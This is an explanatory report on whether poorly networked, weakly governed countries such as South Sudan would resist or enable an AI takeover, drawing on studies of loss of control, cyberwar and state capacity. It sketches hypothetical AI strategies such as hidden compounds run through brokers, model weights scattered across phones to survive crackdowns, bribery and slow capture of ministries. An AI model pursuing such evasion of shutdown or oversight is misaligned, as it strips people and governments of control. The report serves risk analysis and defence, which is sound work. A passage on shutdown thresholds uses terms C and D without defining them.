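# Does low digitization protect fragile states from AI takeover, or leave them defenseless?

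## The question and the terms it uses

An AI takeover occurs when an AI system, or a group of them, gains lasting control over a territory or the whole world against the will of the people there. None has happened, but some researchers and governments are preparing for one, and much of their concern is about infrastructure such as data centres, power grids, payment systems and networks. Rich countries have a lot of this infrastructure, while South Sudan has very little and its government struggles to manage even that. The question is whether a country in this condition would come through a takeover attempt better or worse than a rich one, and both answers seem plausible at first.

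### Two claims about the same country

The hopeful claim is that places with few computers are safer. An example is a district town after ten years of civil war, where the clinic keeps its records in a ledger, the market runs on banknotes, water comes from a hand pump, and the militia commander gives his orders in person. Even an AI that could break into any computer on Earth would find almost nothing to break into there. To control the town, it would need people or machines on the spot, which cost money, take time and attract attention. In its strongest form, the claim is that although the town is poor, dangerous and badly governed, an AI would have to win each thing there separately and physically, and software has little advantage at this over the armed men who already live there.

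The gloomy claim is that such places are in more danger, because nobody in them could notice an AI or get rid of it. In the capital of the same country, the interior ministry controls only some of the districts. Nobody in government has the job of watching the few networks there are, the police have gone months without wages, and three armed groups share the border crossings. An AI working through a broker abroad could set up a trading company there. The company would rent a walled compound with a generator and a satellite dish, and pay guards who don't know whom they work for. The neighbours would see one more foreign business. Even if a foreign intelligence service worked out what was in the compound, no official in the capital could help, because none has police who would go to that street. In its strongest form, the claim is that an AI would keep whatever it got in the country, even if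 little there is worth seizing.

Both scenarios are hypothetical, and both could be true of one country at the same time. The disagreement is over which matters more in an AI takeover, how few digital systems the AI could reach or how few people could stop it.

### Terms for the AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, trace the problem to training. Developers reward a system for the behaviour they want, but the reward they write down never quite matches what they meant, and the people who grade the system's answers sometimes approve ones they shouldn't. The result can be harmless, as when a program wins a game by exploiting a glitch. The more worrying case rests on a further argument about future systems, which is that a capable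 system with almost any unintended goal may find it useful to avoid shutdown, gather resources and eventually seek power. Many misaligned programs, including the one that exploits a glitch, do none of these things.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Governments need a plan for containing the system if regaining control is extremely costly, but if it is impossible, only work done beforehand is useful. He also separates cases in which an AI deliberately undermines human control from accidental ones, such as many systems reacting to one another faster than anyone can supervise.

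Other definitions of loss of control are less strict. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) requires only that operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override a system, and so counts security incidents from the summer of 2026 as loss of control. Usage is looser still in the Chinese literature, where *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (Tsinghua CISS, 2025) found no established definition. The stricter definition suits this report better because the claim that low digitization leaves fragile states defenseless is about places where regaining control would be very hard.

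Takeover is narrower than loss of control. A program that copies itself across rented servers and survives every attempt to delete it is out of control, but it governs nobody. The compound in the capital is a similar case. It might grow into a takeover of the city, or it might do something else for years. The growth doesn't have to be sudden. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts a gradual process in which models come to influence social life, the economy and official decisions.

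A lever is anything through which an AI could cause effects in a country: a network, a payment system, a machine, or a person whom it pays or persuades. A town without computers still has people who could be levers, which undermines the simplest version of the claim that low digitization protects fragile states. A foothold is access or influence that an AI holds in a country and can keep using. If an AI steals a password and the owner changes it the next morning, the password was a lever overnight but not a foothold.

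### Terms for the country

Digitization is how far a society's government, money, utilities and communications run on computers and networks. A society can digitize some of these and not others. In Somalia, for example, mobile-phone payments are common, although the state offers few digital services. Describing a whole country as "poorly networked" can therefore overlook the one system that would matter to an AI.

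State capacity is a government's practical ability to gather information, make decisions, and have them carried out. The term does not imply approval, so a police state that can find any citizen within a day has plenty of capacity.

Manual fallback is the ability to keep a service running by hand, on paper or in cash when its computers fail. Cyber resilience is the broader ability to withstand attacks on computer systems, keep essential services going and recover quickly. A hospital with trained staff, spare paper forms and tested backups has both. A clinic that never owned a computer can keep working from its paper ledger when the network fails, but it has no cyber resilience because it has no systems to defend or restore. A ministry can lack both if it bought computers, gave up its ledgers and let its old clerks go, but has nobody who can repair the server.

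A "fragile state" is a state exposed to violence, poverty or institutional breakdown that it lacks the capacity to manage. One widely used measure is *States of Fragility 2025*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *States of Fragility 2025* defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with too little resilience to manage, absorb or mitigate it, and scores 56 indicators in six dimensions: economic, environmental, political, security, societal and human. It places 61 "contexts", the OECD's term for a category that includes more than states, in the high or extreme range. About 2.1 billion people live in them, a quarter of the world's population, including 72% of its extreme poor. Twenty-four of the 61 are in armed conflict, and another eight are in a state of war.

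A sizeable share of fragile places are not at war, and the category has no sharp boundary. The OECD found some fragility in all 177 contexts it analysed. It has also moved away from the label "fragile states", which it says many people consider binary and politically insensitive. "Fragile state" is still a useful shorthand for the countries near the most fragile end of the scale. The OECD's data come mostly from 2023, so the scale can miss a government that has collapsed since then.

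The other common yardstick is an annual ranking by the Fund for Peace, a non-governmental organisation in Washington. Its *Fragile States Index Annual Report 2024* (2024) gives 179 countries a score out of 120, from 12.7 for Norway to 111.3 for Somalia. The score combines twelve indicators of conflict risk, using a framework that the Fund for Peace first built to assess how vulnerable states are to collapse. The organisation's software scans millions of news articles, speeches and reports, in English or in translation, and its staff combine the results with statistics and qualitative review. This method probably works less well for countries that few journalists can enter.

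Neither measure isolates state capacity. A country can score badly because its government is weak or because a stronger neighbour is bombing it. CIFP's *Data and Methodology*, from a research project at Carleton University in Canada, treats capacity as only one of three components of fragility, alongside authority and legitimacy.

### What "protected" can mean

People who say that low digitization protects a country may have any of three things in mind.

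- The people there suffer less harm.
- An AI is less likely to gain control of the territory.
- The territory is of less use to an AI that seeks power elsewhere.

This report calls these protection from harm, from control and from use. A country can have some of them without the others. Take Chad, which lies in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and ranks tenth on the Fragile States Index. Suppose an AI attacks ports and banks in the countries that export grain, but has no interest in Chad, holds nothing there and gains nothing from it. Chad is then protected from control and from use, but its people may still go hungry because the grain stops arriving.

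Ordinary wars already harm countries far from the fighting. The Fund for Peace describes how the war in Ukraine disrupted supplies of grain and fertilizer, raised food prices, and worsened hunger in the Sahel and the Horn of Africa. Human efforts to stop an AI could do the same. In the most severe class of response that Gruetzemacher considers, governments shut down critical infrastructure, including power and production, and accept catastrophic damage to stop an AI that threatens human survival. He warns that the loss of digital infrastructure could set off a supply-chain catastrophe. Even farmers who have never used a computer may depend on fertilizer imported using electronic paperwork.

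An AI can also benefit from a place without harming the people who live there. The invented compound in the capital harms nobody in the neighbourhood, and its guards are paid, but it is useful to the AI. This might count as a good outcome for people in that city, at least for a while, but people on other continents have reason to fear it.

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure on which an advanced AI would depend: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. He argues that it would need all five to function at global scale, but that some of them alone could be enough for it to survive locally or regionally. If he is right, a country without data centres or factories would be a poor base for a global takeover but could still be an adequate hiding place. How much the lack of infrastructure protects a country from being used by an AI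 would then depend on what the AI is trying to do.

These distinctions matter for reading the evidence. A finding that an AI agent could do little damage to a cash economy is evidence about harm, and perhaps about control, but not about whether the agent could rent a building there.

### Digitization and state capacity are different properties

The hopeful claim is about digitization, while the gloomy claim is about state capacity. All four combinations of high and low digitization and state capacity exist, but many poor, war-damaged countries are low on both, which makes it easy to mistake the two for one condition called "collapse". The numbers in brackets are ranks on the 2024 Fragile States Index, where 1 is the most fragile.

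| | Higher state capacity | Lower state capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Higher digitization | Estonia (154th) | Libya (16th) |
| Lower digitization | North Korea (40th) | South Sudan (3rd) |

Estonians file their taxes and fill their prescriptions online, and have a functioning government. Most Libyans are online too, but rival administrations have contested control of the state for most of the time since 2014. North Korea keeps almost everyone off the global internet, but its officials can monitor and move people throughout the country. South Sudan has few networks, and its government often can't enforce its orders outside the towns.

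Countries are placed in cells by rough judgement, based on their well-known features rather than their ranks. The index scores fragility, and it is a limited guide for this purpose because very different countries can rank close together. North Korea is next to Türkiye (41st), which is far more open and connected. Ukraine, whose cyber defence improved during the war, is 22nd, next to Lebanon. Vision of Humanity's *Record Conflicts Drive Peace to Historic Low as AI Warfare Surges* (2026) likewise puts Sudan and Ukraine among the five least peaceful countries in the world, though their governments differ greatly in what they are able to do.

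Comparing South Sudan with Estonia reveals very little about the two claims, because the countries differ in both digitization and state strength. If South Sudan turned out safer, its lack of networks might be the reason, and might be outweighing a real danger from its weak state. It is more useful to compare countries that are roughly alike in one of these properties. Comparing Estonia with Libya shows how much a weak state adds to the risk for a connected country, and comparing North Korea with South Sudan shows this for countries with few connections.

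If each claim is right about its own property, Libya is the worst off of the four, because an AI would find plenty to seize there and few people could take it back. North Korea should then be the safest from outside control, but this is less certain than it looks. An AI that won over a handful of people at the top of such a state would gain a chain of command that reaches every village, and could use the state's own capacity to control the country.

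Countries also move around the table, at different speeds along each axis. In Myanmar, internet access rose from under 1% of the population in 2011 to roughly 44% in 2020, according to figures cited by Abungu and colleagues. The country's institutions did not improve at a similar pace, and in 2024 it ranked eleventh most fragile on the Fragile States Index. The OECD reports that young people in the most fragile places are increasingly connected. Phones and cheap data can erode any protection that low digitization gives long before the state is capable enough to replace it.

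### What evidence there is

No AI takeover is on record, so all the evidence about how fragile states would fare in one is indirect. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, calls even loss of control "hypothesized" in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The kinds of indirect evidence differ in what they can show.

- Threat models are step-by-step arguments about how an AI might gain power and what would stand in its way. They can show which assumptions a claim depends on. They can't show how likely any of it is.
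- Country comparisons can show whether less digitized or weaker states suffer fewer attacks from human hackers, or only report fewer. The difference matters a good deal where there is no national computer emergency response team (CERT), the office that records and handles such attacks.
- Controlled tests can show what current AI agents manage against defences of known strength on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, and how well AI systems persuade people.
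- Incidents from 2026, in which AI agents got into real systems, can show who noticed and how long it took. The organisations involved were mostly far better equipped than any ministry in South Sudan.
- Case histories of network failure can show what people in weakly defended countries fell back on when payments, phones or government systems stopped, and how much they suffered. The causes were human or accidental, so these cases bear on harm more than on control.
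- Ukraine can show whether a country that ranks as fragile is able to strengthen its cyber defence while a war is going on, and how much outside help that takes.

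## Theory: why an AI could do less in a country with few networks

Low digitization might protect a fragile state because any AI, however capable, can change the physical world only through machines or people that carry out its instructions. An AI that breaks into the computer running a town's water pumps can control the pumps, but if a worker operates them by hand, the AI has to get that worker to act for it. Several researchers have listed what an AI would need to escape human control or do enormous harm, and each item can be checked against what is available in a country like South Sudan.

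### What an AI would need

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, led a study of whether an AI could wipe out humanity. He describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by examining how an AI might use nuclear war, disease and climate change as weapons.

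They found extinction very hard to bring about, though not impossible. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. A combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. In the climate scenario, isolation would not protect them, because a few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases that trap much more heat than carbon dioxide would make the whole planet too hot to live on.

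Villages with few roads and few visitors seem well placed to survive the disease. Many of them also have few computers, but their protection comes from isolation. A capital city with a busy airport would lack that protection even if its health ministry kept its records on paper.

Vermeer's team also worked out four things that an AI would need for any of these plans to succeed:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
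- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade humans to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep going without human support, because finishing the job would take more work after society had started to collapse.

The team thinks an AI that lacked any of the four would fail. Takeover is a less demanding goal than extinction. An AI that sought to rule people could let them keep repairing the generators, so it probably wouldn't need to be fully independent of humans. The other requirements would still apply, except that the AI's objective would be control instead of extinction.

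No country can do anything about the AI's objective, which comes from how developers built and trained the system. South Sudan lacks most of the physical systems an AI would need, since it has no significant missile arsenal and very little industry. Hardly anything there runs without people, so an AI would also lack the means to operate without them. But the country has millions of inhabitants whom an AI could pay or persuade, and whether it could hide among them depends on the state's capacity to notice it, not on digitization. Low digitization therefore hinders an AI on two of the four requirements and has little effect on the other two.

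Gruetzemacher's five infrastructures allow a finer comparison. The entries below are rough judgements about a country like South Sudan.

| Infrastructure | What the country withholds | What an AI might still find there |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Large computing halls | A few servers in a rented building |
| Networks | Fast, dense links between machines | Mobile data and satellite connections |
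| Autonomous robots | Nearly all of them | Imported drones |
| Factories | Production of chips, machines and robots | Repair workshops |
| Power | A national grid worth seizing | Diesel generators and solar panels |

The left-hand gaps are large enough to rule out running a big AI system at full strength from inside the country, but not to rule out storing one there. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that expects a crackdown and splits its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among ordinary people's devices. It leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles and restarts the model when governments seem to be relaxing their emergency measures. He concedes that a model distributed this way might run very slowly. Still, phones are the one kind of computer that has spread quickly in poor countries, and a phone in Juba can store a fragment as well as one in Tallinn.

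### What people hand over

An AI's owners give it much of what it uses, so it doesn't have to seize everything. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is built around this fact. It examines three aspects of an AI's surroundings rather than what the AI is able or inclined to do, which nobody can yet measure well. The deployment context is the AI's job and the setting where it does it. Its affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the setting offers. Its permissions are the authorizations people give it to use those affordances.

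Suppose a finance ministry connects an AI to its payroll. The AI's link to the central bank is an affordance, and its authority to approve payments below a certain sum is a permission. A ministry that pays its soldiers by hand in cash gives an AI neither. Stix and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether an AI needs each affordance, and to grant it only the permissions its job requires. Poorly networked countries limit an AI's affordances and permissions without intending to.

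This accidental protection may not last. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to put AI systems into high-stakes settings, probably leading to what they call a "state of vulnerability". In that state, AI systems already have enough access, resources and capability to cause a loss of control, or could get them unaided, and only a trigger is missing, which could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. A country with paper records should reach that state later than Estonia. Once it starts adopting AI, though, it might do so quickly and carelessly. A ministry with three accountants has a strong reason to let an AI approve every payment, because it lacks the staff to check them, and the accountants may be easily persuaded to grant the AI more access than the work requires.

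*The Loss of Control Playbook* also places loss-of-control scenarios on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it begins. The two claims about fragile states fit these scales fairly well. Low digitization should reduce severity and a weak state should increase persistence, so an event in South Sudan could be small but very hard to end.

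Stix and colleagues use economic impact as a proxy for both scales, which may understate harm in poor countries. These countries have little to lose in dollars, so a disaster that ruined a million subsistence farmers could look mild on such a chart.

### The older argument about cyberwar

Military theorists debated a version of the claim that having few networks protects a country well before anyone wrote playbooks for rogue AI. Jacquelyn Schneider described what she calls the capability/vulnerability paradox in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Digital technology makes an army much more effective but also gives the enemy new things to attack.

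Her clearest example is a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. The analogue version of one Soviet-designed system, the SA-3, needs well-trained operators who can read a difficult screen, and its makers advertise a 50% chance of destroying a target. The digital upgrade is easy to use, receives targets from other radars, and has an advertised chance of 72% to 99%. But an attacker can get into the upgrade through its network, software or outsourced parts, while the analogue version has no network connection for an AI to enter through. Operators of the upgrade also no longer learn how the radar works, so they may not recognise false information or know how to override it.

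Schneider sorts armed forces by how much they rely on digital equipment. Digitally independent states, such as Cuba and Zimbabwe, use almost none of it. Digitally enabled states, such as Japan and Iran, use it but can fight without it. Digitally dependent states can't fight without it, and she thought the United States, the United Kingdom and China were moving in that direction. She attributes independence mostly to small budgets, and its drawback is that independent states are the least likely to win a war.

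Another cell in the central table of CNAS's report matters more for fragile states. It covers countries with low digital capability and high vulnerability, which Schneider labels "digitally-incompetent". She gives no example, but one might be a country whose government buys a cheap foreign system for its border posts, never updates it, shares one password among forty officers and throws out the paper register. The government has gained little and can now lose its border records. Measured by computers per head, this country would be close to Zimbabwe, but it would be much easier for an AI to exploit.

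Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cyber security, and Robert Knake tried to put numbers on the same idea in their book *Cyber War* (2010). They scored five countries on their ability to attack through networks, their ability to defend themselves, and their lack of dependence on networks. A high score on the last measure means a country relies very little on networks.

| Country | Offence | Defence | Lack of dependence | Total |
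|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 2 | 7 | 9 | 18 |
| Russia | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| China | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Iran | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| United States | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

North Korea ranks first of the five countries despite being the weakest at attack. Clarke and Knake gave it 9 for lack of dependence because few of its essential services run on networks, so even a major cyberattack would do almost no damage. They gave it 7 for defence because it has few connections to the outside world and can easily cut them. The United States scores badly on both measures. Its power, transport and supply chains need networks, and private companies own the connections, so the government had no practical way to disconnect the country. *North Korea*, an analysis by CP for the specialist site NK News, likewise reports that some experts rank the country first because of its poor connectivity, and links this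 to the limited chance of a counterattack.

The best reason for adding the columns together is that a country with little to lose can attack another state without much fear of retaliation, so low dependence works as a kind of strength. Otherwise the addition is hard to defend, because it assumes that a point is worth the same in every column, which nobody has shown. If the scales run to ten, a country with no computers would score zero for offence but could score ten in every other column, and so rank as the strongest cyber power.

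The sum also counts North Korea's small number of connections twice in its favour, under both dependence and defence. Without the dependence column, Russia and China tie for first with 11, and North Korea drops to 9, level with the United States. Without the defence column, Russia leads North Korea by 12 to 11. Multiplying the scores, which gives more weight to a very low score in any column, also puts Russia first, by 140 to 126. North Korea's first place therefore depends on the scoring method.

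The offence column hardly matters for an AI takeover, because the AI is the attacker and is unlikely to worry about retaliation from North Korea. The other two columns, defence and low dependence on networks, give North Korea 16 points, China 10, Russia 9, Iran 8 and the United States 3. North Korea's total includes 7 for defence, which requires a government that knows where its cables are, can order somebody to cut them, and can expect that person to obey. South Sudan might well match North Korea's 9 for low dependence, but without such a government it would not earn the 7 for defence.

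### Attacks that don't hold territory

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued against the idea that cyberwar can be decisive, mainly because most damage done through networks is temporary. Engineers restart the power station, airports reopen, and the victim fixes the weakness that let the attacker in. A network attack has lasting political effects only if somebody uses the interruption to act physically, such as by moving troops across a border while the defenders can't communicate.

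Gartzke compares a pure network attack to a hypothetical version of Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, in which the bombs disabled American ships for only hours, days or perhaps weeks. Japan would have brought on a total war and gained almost nothing, unless it had an invasion of the American mainland ready to follow. His example of a network attack that worked is Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, when the attacks on Georgian networks accompanied an invasion.

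An AI that blacked out Juba for a week would not control the city. It would still need armed people or machines in the streets, and would have to keep them there. This partly supports the claim that low digitization protects fragile states, but the same is true of Tallinn. If temporary damage can't conquer anyone, rich countries are protected too, and the only added benefit of having few networks is that there is less to damage.

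Gartzke concludes that network attacks favour strong states over weak ones, because only attackers who can follow up with force benefit from them. The states with most to fear are those already open to invasion, including the technologically backward ones that people assume are insulated. The danger from an AI therefore depends on whether it has force it can use. If it has none, it can't hold any country. If it commands a captured army, a fleet of drones or a well-paid militia, the country with the weakest army is the easiest to take, even if that country keeps its records on paper.

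Gartzke's argument fits an AI imperfectly, because it is about attackers who want to coerce or conquer an opponent. Such attackers have to identify themselves, since nobody can surrender to an anonymous enemy. An AI that wanted a foothold would not need anyone to surrender and would have good reason to stay hidden. Gartzke considers espionage the most convincing case for the internet changing political conflict, and a hidden foothold is more like espionage than war.

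### Paper backups and the cost of a shutdown

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) makes the most detailed theoretical case for keeping some things off the network. Dubber and Lazar define a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous AI that plans and carries out attacks on computer systems for a state. They expect governments to build such agents to threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, and they worry that one could escape human control.

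They contrast a software agent with a robot weapon that goes out of control. The robot soon runs short of fuel, ammunition and spare parts, so they compare it to an industrial accident. Software needs no supply line, and it can copy itself. An agent that has spread pieces of itself over many machines can repair its network when defenders remove some of them, and on an internet with billions of vulnerable devices, the defenders may never know whether they have removed them all. This partly answers Gartzke, because the intruder stays even if each outage is short. But ruling a district would take much more than staying on a network.

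Dubber and Lazar describe a hypothetical attack that shows how a paper backup can protect an election. A government tells its agent to disrupt an election in another country. The agent breaks into the electoral commission, finds the server that stores the voter rolls, and gets into the backups too. It reads in the commission's documents that staff print the rolls a week before polling day, so it wipes everything eight days before the vote. The plan depends on there being no paper copy yet. If the commission had kept a recent printout, officials could have copied it out and held the election.

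Dubber and Lazar therefore want operators of essential services to keep manual controls, non-digital copies of important records, and ways of signalling and recovering that need no network. They also want operators to divide networks into segments, so that an agent in the water system can't move to the power grid. They argue that analogue systems might be the only trustworthy way to coordinate repairs after a widespread infiltration.

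Dubber and Lazar recommend redundancy, which means having two ways of doing something so that one is left when the other fails. They say they are not calling for a wholesale return to manual operation, and their argument shouldn't be read as praise for countries that never digitized. A clinic with only a paper ledger has no backup. An AI can't delete the ledger, but a fire, a flood or a militia can destroy it. Manual fallback also takes staff, stationery and fuel, which fragile states often lack, so a service that once worked on paper may not be able to do so in a crisis.

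The claim that low digitization protects fragile states is stronger when applied to deliberate network shutdowns. Gruetzemacher proposes that governments should take drastic measures to contain an AI roughly when the expected damage from leaving it alone exceeds the damage the measures would do.

In a rich country, C is very large because supermarkets, hospitals, wages and freight all depend on digital systems. Officials would hesitate to turn off the network, and an AI could use the delay. In a district where people pay in cash and draw water by hand, a shutdown does much less harm, so a government could order one earlier and on weaker evidence. It could also tolerate more false alarms and leave the network off for months while specialists looked for remnants of the AI. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI from trying to take over at all, and a threat is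 easier to believe when carrying it out would do little harm.

Not every country with few networks has a low C. In Somalia, turning off the phone network would also stop mobile payments. Shutting down power as well as networks would stop pumps and refrigerators in poor countries' cities. A local shutdown also would not stop an AI that runs on servers in another country.

D is also smaller in a place with little to damage, so the rule doesn't always recommend acting sooner. It does so mainly when the AI threatens people elsewhere, for example by using the country as a hiding place. The country could then help the rest of the world a great deal while losing little itself, if somebody there had the authority to act. A global shutdown is much harder to arrange, as Vermeer's work on the options has found.

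### Ways around the missing networks

An AI doesn't have proportionally fewer ways to act in a country with fewer computers, because it can still hire people when it finds no computers to break into. It needs one low-bandwidth connection into the country, perhaps to a broker with a satellite phone, who can pass on instructions by voice and pay wages in cash. Radio can also carry a message to people who have never been online. In 1994, when Rwanda had hardly any computers, the radio station RTLM incited its listeners there to murder.

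Working through people has drawbacks, though, because they are slow, cost money, and may reveal the plan. An AI that has hacked a payment system can make a million payments as easily as one, but to pay a million bribes it would need an organisation of people to deliver them, some of whom would keep the money. Vermeer and his RAND colleague Heitzenrater, on whose work Gruetzemacher draws, want security engineers to push a superintelligent AI towards relying on people in this way. If there is no system it can be certain of hacking, it has to try persuasion, which may fail or expose it.

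A lack of networks pushes an AI toward working through people, without anyone having to arrange it. This is riskier for the AI where people can safely refuse and where somebody will act on a report. A hungry policeman who is owed six months' wages has less reason to refuse a bribe, and he may have no superior who would act if he reported it. The risk also depends on how persuasive AI systems are, which experiments can measure. On balance, a lack of networks would still limit an AI's speed and scale, because it would probably gain influence more slowly through people than through machines and could not be everywhere at once.

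Robots threaten even that advantage. The hopeful claim assumes that physical force needs people, who have to be fed and can change sides. An AI with enough capable robots could guard a compound or patrol a town without human help. For now, the supply problems that Dubber and Lazar describe would be especially bad in a country with poor roads and no reliable power, where a replacement part might take weeks to arrive. Those problems shrink as robots become cheaper and sturdier, and a fragile state could not slow this down because the factories would be in other countries.

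Gruetzemacher proposes building robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorization, a coded permission that is practically impossible to forge, from equipment under human control. A robot in a district without a network couldn't receive the code and would stop, so lack of connection would protect the district more than it does today. This would work only if manufacturers everywhere had already built the requirement into the hardware and the people issuing the codes had not lost control to the AI.

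A takeover could also be decided outside the country. If an AI gained control of the largest economies and their armed forces, it would not need to win over South Sudan building by building. It could ignore the country and deal with it later with overwhelming strength. In the meantime, people in Juba might notice little change except in the price of imports. Only the AI's indifference would protect them from harm and control, and they would have no way to make that indifference last. Events elsewhere would also determine the outcome in RAND's climate scenario, because the gases would warm South Sudan wherever the AI had made them.

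This limits what anyone can conclude from the RAND study. Vermeer's team considered only human extinction and states that global catastrophe or societal collapse did not qualify. By that standard, an AI that left 800,000 people alive would have failed, regardless of who governed them.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had gained sovereignty over people could order some of them to kill the others, and that past genocides show this takes very little technology. The AI would also have no deadline, since people who had lost control would probably not get it back. If that is right, dispersal only postpones extinction. But this assumes that the AI already has control, and the hopeful claim is that scattered people without networks are hard to bring under control.

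History suggests that ruling a country with few networks is hard but far from impossible. European empires governed large rural populations in Africa before telephones or radio reached them, using small numbers of officials who worked through local chiefs and hired soldiers. Those populations were adaptable, numerous and dispersed, but they still lost their self-government. Colonial rule was often thin outside the towns, and people in remote districts could avoid much of it by moving or ignoring orders. An AI that ruled through intermediaries might have the same trouble. It would hold the capital, the border crossings and the mines, while many villagers would live much as before under a government they had not chosen and could not remove.

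## Theory: why a weak state might not notice or stop an AI

To remove an AI from a country, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, work out that an AI is causing it, and then reach the machines or people the AI depends on. In a weak state, each step can fail for ordinary reasons, such as unpaid inspectors or roads the army doesn't control. War and poverty may also lead a government to invite the AI in.

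Kempkey and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a weak state might fail to notice or stop an AI. They study "non-great-power conflict", which covers civil wars, proxy wars, wars involving armed groups, and any war between states that doesn't pit great powers against each other. They ask whether such wars could lead to catastrophe by drawing in great powers, helping terrorists, or making loss of control over AI more harmful. Only the loss-of-control argument is relevant here, and because it is about war rather than fragility, it doesn't cover the many fragile places that are not at war.

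### Why a government at war might let an AI in

Suppose an army is losing a town every week, and a supplier offers it an AI that plans deliveries of fuel and ammunition. Testing the system properly would take three months, and by then there may be no army left to supply. Kempkey and colleagues argue that war makes delay more dangerous in this way, so if safety makes an AI slower or less capable, armies at war will accept a less safe one. They mean AI connected to military command, supply and intelligence, which is much riskier than a chatbot that gives a soldier advice.

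The argument assumes that safety has noticeable drawbacks and that commanders fear defeat more than a malfunction. Both assumptions could be wrong. An army close to defeat could collapse if a system sent its last fuel to the wrong town, so it might prefer an unremarkable system that works. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge this, and are also unsure whether small wars add much to the pressure that competition over AI would create anyway.

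A long war also leaves government posts vacant. Experienced officials die, emigrate or go to the front, and an AI can take over running the payroll, reading intercepted messages or allocating fuel. Each job gives the AI more information about the country and more power to issue orders and act without waiting for approval. Because nobody reviews its decisions one by one, signs of misalignment can go unseen for a long time. Kempkey and colleagues consider this argument strongest for fragile states in prolonged conflict, because these have the most vacant posts to fill.

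In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario they call institutional compromise, in which an organisation installs an AI for a legitimate purpose and the AI goes beyond what its operators intended. The AI need not be hostile, and they think today's systems already have the capabilities required. As the AI proves useful, staff check its work less carefully, lose track of what it has done, and hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

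Gruetzemacher calls the same process "slow capture" when it happens across a whole society. Dependence on AI spreads, people lose the skills to do the work themselves, and oversight erodes. A ministry in a fragile state may have lost those skills before it began using AI.

Slow capture could be especially hard to reverse where a government doesn't need its people much. Most governments rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives citizens some leverage. Oil has paid for most of South Sudan's budget since independence, so its government already depends less on taxpayers than most. If AI systems replaced the clerks and later the soldiers, citizens would lose most of their remaining leverage. An AI could then end up running the country without overthrowing anybody, and without any single event that would prompt citizens to raise the alarm.

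AI could also make a weak state stronger. Many armies in poor countries pay "ghost soldiers", who exist only on the payroll and whose wages go to their officers. An AI that found the ghosts would free money to pay real soldiers and police, who would then be more likely to act on reports of a suspicious compound. Kempkey and colleagues mention better record-keeping, better coordination and less corruption as possible benefits, though they regard this counterargument as even more speculative than the danger it answers. They think the outcome depends on whether the AI supports human oversight or replaces it. One system could easily do both, by removing the ghosts and then becoming the only record of who is in the army.

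All of this assumes that poor governments and armed groups will get highly capable AI. They might get it from a foreign patron, or from developers who publish a model's weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run it. Abungu and colleagues expect patrons to supply AI weapons much as they supply other arms, and note that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have faced accusations of sending drones and weapons to the sides in Sudan's war. If the technology spreads slowly, the danger from local deployment comes later. The assumption matters less for an AI that starts abroad and reaches the country by hiring a broker, since no local government has to acquire the technology.

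### Observability, attribution and intervention

Kempkey and colleagues identify three problems with catching an AI in a war zone: observability, attribution and intervention. The rented compound in the capital shows how each would arise.

People responsible for monitoring AI may have no reliable information about what is happening in a war zone. In a highly digitized city like Tallinn, a building full of servers would show up in electricity meter readings, the company register and tax returns. A similar building in a war zone could generate its own power, and the company register may no longer exist. Journalists and aid workers often notice what governments miss, but they tend to leave when the fighting gets close.

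People may see the damage without being able to trace it to an AI (the attribution problem). If customs revenue at a border post dropped by a third in a well-run country, this would be strange enough to bring in auditors. In a fragile state, an official could suspect a corrupt officer, a smuggling ring, a rebel tax or a foreign intelligence service, and would probably be right to suspect any of them before an AI. If a hundred such losses go unexplained every year, one caused by an AI won't stand out.

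Sometimes no single AI system may be to blame. Kempkey and colleagues warn that in a war with many sides, AI systems from different suppliers could react to one another in ways nobody planned. An army's targeting system might treat a militia's drone movements as preparation for an attack, and the militia's system might treat the army's response the same way. The fighting could escalate even if neither system was misaligned, so an investigator looking for a rogue AI would find both systems working as designed.

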